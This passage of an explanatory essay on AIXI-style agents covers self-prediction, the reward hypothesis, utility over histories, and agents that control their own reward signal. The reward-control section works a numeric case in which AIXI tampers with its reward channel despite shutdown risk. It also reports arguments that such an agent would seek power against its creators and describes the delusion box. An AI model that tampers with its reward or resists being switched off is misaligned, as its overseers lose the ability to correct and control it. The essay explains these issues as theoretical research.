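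AIXI's omission of equally powerful agents has a cleaner fix than its other omissions. The fix changes only the list of environments, and the agent still updates by Bayes' rule and plans by expected reward. It can now reason about another agent like itself, but because it is still outside its world, it cannot reason about the faulty chip in the hot room.

### Agents that predict themselves

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each of their hypotheses is a *universe*, a single program that generates both, so they can learn about their environment from their own behaviour. Self-AIXI cannot do this because it keeps separate lists of policies and environments.

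This matters most when the environment contains a similar agent. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself, for these rewards:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

An agent that considers the copy's choice independent of its own will defect, since defecting earns more whatever the copy does. An embedded agent may assign probability 0.9 to the copy making the same choice it does. It then expects 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from cooperating and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these rewards, it cooperates whenever the probability of a matching choice exceeds about 0.71.

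A simplicity prior produces this belief without anyone programming it in. A universe that contains two copies of a 10,000-bit agent takes only slightly more than 10,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 20,000. The prior therefore assigns higher probability to universes in which agents resemble each other.

The agent's cooperation depends on a disputed decision rule as well as on embedding. The agent follows *evidential* decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the rest of the world. Under *causal* decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, an agent with the same list of universes would defect, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. The paper adopts the evidential rule partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible, and partly because present-day predictive models estimate ordinary conditional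 probabilities.

The convergence theorem requires the agent to give some weight to the true universe, which now includes the agent itself. The agent must also give every possible history a probability above zero, because otherwise it could not evaluate actions it never expects to take. Under these conditions, its predictions converge to the truth, and several such agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes, so a bad prior can still mislead an embedded agent.

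An agent can predict actions as well as percepts and still fail the first condition. Joint AIXI, a simpler design, uses Solomonoff's ordinary predictor for both together, but its own behaviour falls outside its list, just as AIXI's does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore needs an oracle too, and offers two. A reflective oracle lets agents have different priors and plan without limit, but it fills in arbitrary answers for programs that never finish. The new *reflective universal inductor* leaves those programs out and answers questions about the predictions of the universal mixture itself. With this oracle, however, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

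An embedded agent in the hot room could learn that it tends to press the wrong button there, but whether it would use this knowledge depends on how it plans. The fully optimal version ignores its self-model when planning and assumes that all its later choices will be optimal, so it makes the same mistake as AIXI. A version that optimises only its next action, and uses the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards, would value the hot room at 0.5 and stay in the cool one.

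This second version has weaker guarantees. The proof that it converges to optimal planning needs a further condition, which the paper shows that agents with Solomonoff's prior don't satisfy. Letting the agent optimise more and more steps ahead removes the need for the condition, but the agent then goes back to assuming that it will choose well for a long time. Expecting its own mistakes makes an agent a better model of a physical machine, but harder to prove theorems about.

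### Whether every goal is a reward

The agents discussed so far all pursue reward, whether they are inside or outside their world. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out which preferences can be expressed this way, at least when the reward depends only on the current step.

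Four of the conditions are the usual axioms of expected-utility theory. The agent can compare any two prospects, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not change which of the two it prefers. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The fifth condition concerns time. If two futures A and B both begin with the same extra step s, the difference between their values must change by a fixed factor γ:

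u(s, then A) − u(s, then B) = γ · (u(A) − u(B))

Rearranging this shows that u(s, then A) − γ·u(A) is the same number for every future A. If we call that number r, the reward for step s, then u(s, then A) = r + γ·u(A), which is the usual discounted sum.

David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that some very simple tasks can't be expressed with a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a light alternates between red and green whatever the agent does, and the agent presses A or B each time. Its task is to press the same button for both colours, and either button will do. With a Markov reward, a policy's total is one number for its choice on red plus another for its choice on green. The totals for "always A" and "always B" therefore have the same sum as the totals for the two policies that switch buttons, so the two correct policies can't both earn more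 than the two incorrect ones.

AIXI avoids this failure because its rewards may depend on the whole history, so the environment can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the same button as last time. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that results about the reward hypothesis typically make Markov assumptions that don't apply to AIXI.

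History-based rewards, however, can't express every preference. Suppose someone wants the largest average gain that keeps the risk of disaster to 1% or less. Plan A gains 10 with no risk, and plan B gains 20 with a 2% risk, so this person prefers A to B. Choosing between the plans by coin toss has a 1% risk and an average gain of 15, so the person likes that best. But the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between those of the two plans, so if B is worse than A, the coin toss must also be worse than A. Safety rules often take this form, so an agent that couldn't pursue such a goal would lack something people ask of problem solvers, although defenders of expected utility would call the preference irrational.

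### AIXI with other goals

Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI by letting a designer assign a utility to each entire history, without needing a reward signal. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth 0, it is always better to wait one more step before pressing, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

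In principle, rewards could produce almost the same behaviour as a utility function. At each step, an environment could reward the agent for any increase in the utility it is guaranteed to get. For a continuous utility function, these rewards add up to the right total, although some may have to be very large to offset the discount. The main difference is that an agent given rewards has to learn its goal from the numbers it receives, whereas an agent given a utility function knows from the beginning how good every history would be.

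The new definition has to deal with hypotheses that stop. If a program's probabilities for the next percept add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 could be the chance that the agent dies, or it could mean that the program makes no prediction in those cases. Under the second reading, Wyeth and Hutter treat the missing probability as total ignorance and use an average, the *Choquet integral*, that counts it as if the worst possible continuation followed.

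In a "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 has an equal chance of giving a reward of 2 or killing the agent. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, treating the ending as death or as ignorance of what follows gives the same values, because no continuation is worse than receiving nothing.

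The scale of the rewards now matters. If we subtract 3 from both, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the deadly one −1/3, so the agent chooses the deadly policy. The only difference is that being dead, at 0, is now better than being alive. With a general utility function, the designer has to decide explicitly how good or bad each ending is.

This partly answers the critics who say that AIXI can't represent its own death. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of dying, so the agent could represent the danger of an anvil and still misjudge it.

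### Control of the reward signal

In a physical robot, the reward must arrive through something like a wire or a radio receiver. If AIXI learns that it can tamper with this channel and set the reward itself, it has a very effective way to maximise reward. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step. Tampering yields nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step forever, but people catch the robot 5% of the time and switch it off. With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering is worth the equivalent of 0.95 × 0.99^10, or about 0.86, per step, so AIXI tampers. Better supervision would deter it only by reducing its chance of success below about 66%.

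The anonymous specialist accepted that AIXI might do this and compared it to a person taking drugs. The behavior is correct by AIXI's own standard, so the mistake lies with people who want clean floors or new medicines and give the agent a number to stand for them. Wyeth and Hutter also report the argument that AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. People who can switch off an agent put its future reward at risk.

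Replacing the reward with another objective doesn't automatically help. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter everything it perceives. They considered agents based on AIXI that sought reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeker would not use the box constantly, because percepts it creates itself teach it nothing about the world.

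A utility function over histories can do better, because a history includes the agent's actions. Suppose a robot should keep a warehouse full. It could stock the shelves or tape a photograph of full shelves over its camera. The camera images would be the same, but the second history includes taping up the photograph, and most programs that fit that history contain an empty warehouse. A utility function that averages over those programs would give that history a low value.

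In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed a variant of AIXI whose preferences likewise concern what happens inside the environment's program. This requires someone to specify what counts as a full shelf in every possible program, including programs that simulate only atoms and have no variable for shelves. A general utility function allows such a specification but doesn't supply it. The problem of an agent controlling its own reward signal therefore seems fixable within the theory in principle, but only for goals that someone can define without referring to a sensor.

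### When thinking has consequences

These repairs change what the agent considers possible, what it predicts or what it values, but none lets it decide how much to think. Another game from MIRI shows why this can matter. A robot and its partner each get 2 if they cooperate. The robot can also exploit a cooperating partner, which gives the robot 3 and the partner nothing, but working out how takes a lot of computation. If the partner defects, both get 1. The partner can't read the robot's code, but it can feel heat, and it defects whenever the robot's processor warms up.

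A program that cooperates with almost no computation gets a payoff of 2. AIXItl runs a huge number of programs before every action, so it always heats up and gets 1. It could learn that its partner defects every time, but it could not stop computing, because computing isn't one of the actions it can choose.

In AIXI's theory, an environment responds only to actions, so two programs that choose the same actions always receive the same reward and have the same Legg–Hutter score. In this game, their rewards may differ because one program may run hotter. Changing the prior or utility function would not fix this, and neither would adding an oracle. The theory would have to rank programs running on physical machines instead of policies.

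Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality already counts the delay while a program computes. Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 with *space-time embedded intelligence*, in which the environment runs the agent's code and can change it. This definition needs no special rules for an agent that overheats, dies or rewrites its own memory. But it only states what the best program would achieve. Unlike AIXI's definition, it does not specify how that program should learn or plan, so the designer still has to work that out.
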